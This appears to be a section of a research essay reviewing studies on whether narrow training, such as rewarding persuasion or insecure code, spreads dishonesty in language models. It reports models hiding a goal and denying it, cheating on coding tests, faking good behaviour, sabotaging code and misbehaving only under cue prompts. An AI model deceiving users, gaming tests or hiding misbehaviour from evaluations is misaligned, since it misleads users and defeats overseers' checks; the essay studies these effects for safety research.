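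Their last model shows how a belief can depend on the role a model is playing. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but when the model gave free customers the same denial, the probe flagged only 2% of cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-plan character may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal.

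A model trained to prosecute could likewise accept a claim in court that it would reject outside. Wei and colleagues found higher error rates in role, which is consistent with this, although the rates were already higher before RL. Neither team working on probes tested a model trained to change attitudes. Such a test would need to probe the same model in and out of its role, before and after training, on claims that help each side.

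## Evidence on how far narrow training spreads

If a model trained as a prosecutor invents evidence only in court, a developer can limit the harm by restricting where the model is used. The harm is much wider if the model also becomes less honest when asked to summarise a contract. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutor models also fabricated more in two other persuasion tasks. But no published study appears to have trained a model to change people's attitudes and then tested its honesty on tasks where it wasn't asked to persuade. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who lied repeatedly and of models trained on other kinds of bad behaviour.

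### Spread in people

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, found that people's self-serving lies grew with repetition. According to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, eighty adults saw pictures of a glass jar holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who supposedly had a worse view, on how much money was in it. In one condition, the adviser earned more the further the partner overestimated, while the partner earned money for accuracy. The advisers' lies in this condition grew over 60 rounds. When lying helped only the partner, advisers still lied, but by a constant amount.

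Twenty-five of the advisers did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in regions that respond to emotion, mainly the amygdala, was high when they first lied and fell as they kept lying, and a larger drop predicted a bigger lie afterwards. The researchers suspect that lying feels less bad each time, which would mean c, the personal cost of lying in the first toy calculation, shrinks with practice. A model's fabrications can become more frequent without any such feeling, because the more it produces, the more training can reinforce.

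Other experiments have not found that lying escalates. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had people roll a die under a cup and report the number. Participants were told that higher numbers would earn a larger bonus. Honest reports would average 3.5. In the first experiment, 40 people averaged 3.82 over the first half of 90 rolls and 3.70 over the second, so lying declined if anything. Every roll counted towards the bonus, whereas Garrett and colleagues had based payment on one random round. To see whether this explained the difference, the researchers tried both rules with 46 more people and found no significant increase under either. Their experiments also had no partner to mislead and required participants to memorise strings of letters, so they weren't direct replications. But Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, who reviewed 90 experiments with similar private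 reports, also found no clear trend in those with repeated decisions.

*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) reports six experiments in which repeated transgressions could turn into continuous dishonesty. Small steps may not be the usual route, though. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* describes four experiments in which people were more likely to do something seriously unethical when the chance arose suddenly than after giving in to minor temptations. All these results need some caution, because *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* analysed 286 test statistics from 99 articles and estimated that few would replicate.

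The advisers in Garrett and colleagues' study told bigger lies in the same task, which doesn't show that they became less honest in others. A 2014 experiment by Alain Cohn and colleagues is more relevant because it tested whether a person's job affects their honesty in an unrelated task. According to Vranka and Houdek's summary in *Many faces of bankers' identity* (2015), bank employees who had just answered questions about their work reported winning 58.2% of coin flips, compared with 51.6% for those who had answered questions about their leisure. With a fair coin, this implies that the first group misreported about 16% of their losses as wins, and the second about 3%.

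Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakens honesty. Vranka and Houdek dispute that inference. Questions about banking may also bring to mind money or the public's image of bankers, and either could explain the result. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019) repeated the task with 1,282 people in five populations. Thinking about work didn't significantly increase dishonesty among 148 bankers in the Middle East or 620 in Asia and the Pacific, or among people in other professions. But the researchers had approached 27 financial institutions, many of which worried about what the study might find, so perhaps only banks with a sound culture took part.

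Even if the original result is right, the bankers had chosen their profession, and the experiment measured the effect of reminding them of their work, not the effect of doing it. None of these experiments paid people to persuade and then tested their honesty elsewhere. The human evidence therefore offers little guidance on how far the effects of a persuasion reward would spread.

### From insecure code to dishonesty

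With models, researchers can train a copy on one narrow behaviour and compare it with the original on any other. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the misaligned models were only 47.4% accurate. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind is called emergent misalignment.

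According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. The flaws in the code therefore weren't enough to cause it, and the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than its contents.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether dishonesty spreads in the same way. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, then used a test called MASK. The test asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, for example by having it answer customers about a product that contains harmful substances. On one part of the test, the honesty score was 34.3 after wrong mathematics, compared with 56.9 after correct mathematics, and wrong medical advice lowered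 the score from 55.1 to 38.0. On another part, insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong mathematics raised it.

A second test, DeceptionBench, looks for final answers that contradict what the model believes and has written in its reasoning. The percentages of deceptive answers were:

| Subject of the training | Correct examples | Subtly bad examples | Severely bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
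| Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Medical advice | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

Training on each of the six bad datasets led to more deception than training on correct examples on the same subject, which is good evidence of some spread. But the original model's deception rate was 26.9%, so training on the most severely flawed code left that rate unchanged. Judging by the percentages, the test has fewer than 200 scored questions, so a gap of 5 points is only about nine answers.

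Hu and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to a reward from an audience. GPT-4o-mini played people seeking help from an AI therapist, in 50 scenarios such as an office worker's urge to start binge drinking again, and rated how satisfied they were. Some of these users were benign and others had biased or harmful ideas about what they wanted. Llama then learned to imitate the conversations that had satisfied users most. Its rate of deception on DeceptionBench, which has nothing to do with those conversations, was:

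| Share of users who were biased | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The researchers emphasise that having 10% biased users is enough to cause harm, but the increase at that level is about five answers, so the rise across the whole range is better evidence. The top row may matter most for persuasion, because training on the satisfaction of entirely benign users barely changed the deception rate (27.9%, compared with 26.9% before). The increases in the lower rows may therefore come from the harmful advice that biased users liked, and not from learning to please an audience. Training on a persuasion reward would produce results like the lower rows if the reward favoured fabrication, but might produce results like the top row if it favoured honest argument.

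These models learned by imitation, whereas developers would probably use RL to train a persuader. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL on coding tasks from the company's production training, where cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious people and attempt to sabotage code. After further training on ordinary chat, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

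*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* found a more limited kind of spread. Its models played five games, each with a loophole that let them score well without doing the task properly. The tricks they learned carried over to new tasks and to other models trained on their outputs. The paper calls these tricks generalizable skills, which fits its results, since a model that finds loopholes in a new game is applying what it learned. A coding model that starts to sabotage its users' work after learning to cheat on tests has acquired a tendency that the cheating didn't require.

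### One character or many habits

Narrow training could strengthen a general character that affects every task, or it could build many separate habits. Extending the toy calculation slightly shows how the results would differ. Let the logit for lying in court be g + h₁ and the logit for lying in some other task be g + h₂, where g is a shared tendency and each h belongs to one task. Training in court raises g and h₁ equally, because they affect the court logit equally, so the other task's logit rises half as much as the court logit. If lying in court goes from 10% to 95%, the court logit rises by about 5.1, and a rate of 1% in the other task becomes about 12%, whereas it would stay at 1% without g.

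Researchers have found something like g by breaking models' activations down into features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies the feature in GPT-4o that, when strengthened, was most effective at making the original model misaligned. In GPT-4o's training data, this feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By adjusting single features, they induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

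This is the best evidence so far for the inherited pattern. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. The two accounts are compatible, because Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training also suppressed features connected with safety and the model's identity as an assistant.

The training examples don't have to be harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, which didn't happen after training on popular tastes. Habits learned from answers about music and art wouldn't include hostility to people. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent in the odd answers and moves away from its usual helpful character.

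### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

Narrow training can spread in ways that the usual tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open questions, and its score on TruthfulQA didn't fall. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone told it they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip.

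Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful answers produced a larger effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python template, which made the question look more like the code it had trained on. With the same template and only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary examples also behaved well on standard tests but badly when the prompt resembled code.

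The cue brings out more than the trained habit, since the questions weren't about recipes or programming. A character can therefore affect many kinds of behavior while appearing only under certain conditions. In the toy calculation, honest examples from other tasks would lower the h term for each of those tasks, which could hide a raised g without removing it. The raised g would still show up in a new task that resembled court and that the honest examples hadn't covered.

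If the result holds, Cohn's bankers behaved similarly, because a reminder of work affected their honesty in an unrelated task. A company that trains a general-purpose model partly on persuasion risks producing a model that passes ordinary honesty tests but misleads people whenever a conversation starts to look like a sale.

Some training appears to stay narrow, at least within the limits of the tests. When Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical advice into an ordinary training set, Llama's deception rate did not clearly increase until the bad advice made up 30% of the data, and at 50% the rate was back to 26.7%, about the same as with no bad advice. A Qwen model was more sensitive. Its deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% bad advice, and 1% reduced its honesty on MASK by a quarter. Both models kept their general abilities, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the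 change.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting reduces the spread by requesting the bad behaviour during training. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and remove it when people use the model. Tan and colleagues found that this one sentence greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, and a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the behaviour did not have this effect.

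Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning fits this. If a model has probability p of producing the behaviour in an example, training on that example pushes up the behaviour's logit in proportion to 1 − p. If the instruction raised the probability of bad behaviour from 10% to 90%, the push at the start of training would be one-ninth as large.

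RL would work somewhat differently, because the push in the earlier calculation, 0.2 × p(1 − p), is 0.018 at both 10% and 90%. The instruction could still help, because the logit has to rise by only 2.4 to get from 90% to 99%, compared with 6.8 from 10%. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling their model during RL that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat.

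In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics problems, written entirely in capitals. When the training prompts said that the model always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English, often still in capitals. This resembles Festinger and Carlsmith's finding that people paid $20 to lie changed their view less than people paid $1. In both cases, a strong outside reason for an act seems to reduce its effect on whoever performs it. But dissonance theory explains the human result by discomfort, which can't explain the result with GPT-4.1 because speaking Spanish needs no excuse.

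The conditions that strengthen the two effects also differ. In dissonance theory, the effect is stronger when people feel responsible for the act. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the comparison was possible. The human effect may also not exist in the form the theory predicts, since free choice made no difference to students' attitudes in the large replication.

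Self-perception is a closer human parallel, because people who act on request have less reason to infer their own character from the act. Marks and colleagues' example of a child who plays a bully in a school play also fits. An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that what a model has learned about a character can matter. They first trained a model to expect someone called Bob to speak Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. But this doesn't establish that the model draws conclusions about itself, because any instruction that makes Spanish more likely, for whatever reason, also reduces how much training pushes the model to change.

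The protection is incomplete. Tan and colleagues could still elicit broad misalignment from an inoculated model with the instruction "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions worded like the inoculation could trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite. Small changes in wording also matter during training. In Wichers and colleagues' test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

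Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on persuasive text, training a small model on 24,000 ChangeMyView replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Four of five instructions that asked for a mean or harassing reply made the model less abusive after training, and a model judge rated its replies as slightly more persuasive. This suggests developers can separate persuasiveness from at least one bad trait that comes with it. The experiment didn't test dishonesty, though, and the model learned by imitating replies, not by earning a reward for changing minds.

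The Old Bailey training did the opposite of inoculation. Its prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward favoured fabrication, so whenever a fabrication succeeded, the prosecutor was also rewarded for disobeying instructions. If Tan and colleagues are right, this should make dishonesty spread further than it would under a prompt that permitted invention, as in a game. No one seems to have compared the two prompts.

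### Whether good behaviour spreads

Narrow training might improve a model's behaviour broadly as well as worsen it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits.

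That last result suggests that a penalty for fabrication, such as the one Wei and colleagues used, could teach a model to stop inventing evidence in trials without making it more honest in general. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, is pessimistic about alignment training. He says that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

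Bad behaviour seems to spread more easily than good behaviour partly because researchers judge the two differently. They report that misalignment has spread when 8% of a model's answers on a new subject are misaligned, but that alignment training has failed to generalise when 92% are good, even though the same model could fit both descriptions.

### The missing test of persuasion training

Researchers could start by testing Wei and colleagues' prosecutors on tasks that involve no persuasion, such as summarising a report or listing a medicine's side effects. They could compare the original model, the model trained only on belief shift and the model trained with a penalty. Including the penalised model would separate the effect of rewarding fabrication from the effect of training on trials for 100 or more steps. Each task would need two versions, one plain and one with some feature of the trials,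 such as a numbered list of evidence or a reader who is hard to convince. If only the second version produced false claims, the training would have spread in the way Dubiński and colleagues describe, and researchers who used only the plain version would have missed it.

The test would also need to measure two kinds of dishonesty. If the models only invented more facts, they might have learned a skill or lost the ability to check a list. A change of character would be the better explanation if they also lied about their own mistakes, or denied breaking a rule, when nothing in the trials had rewarded that.
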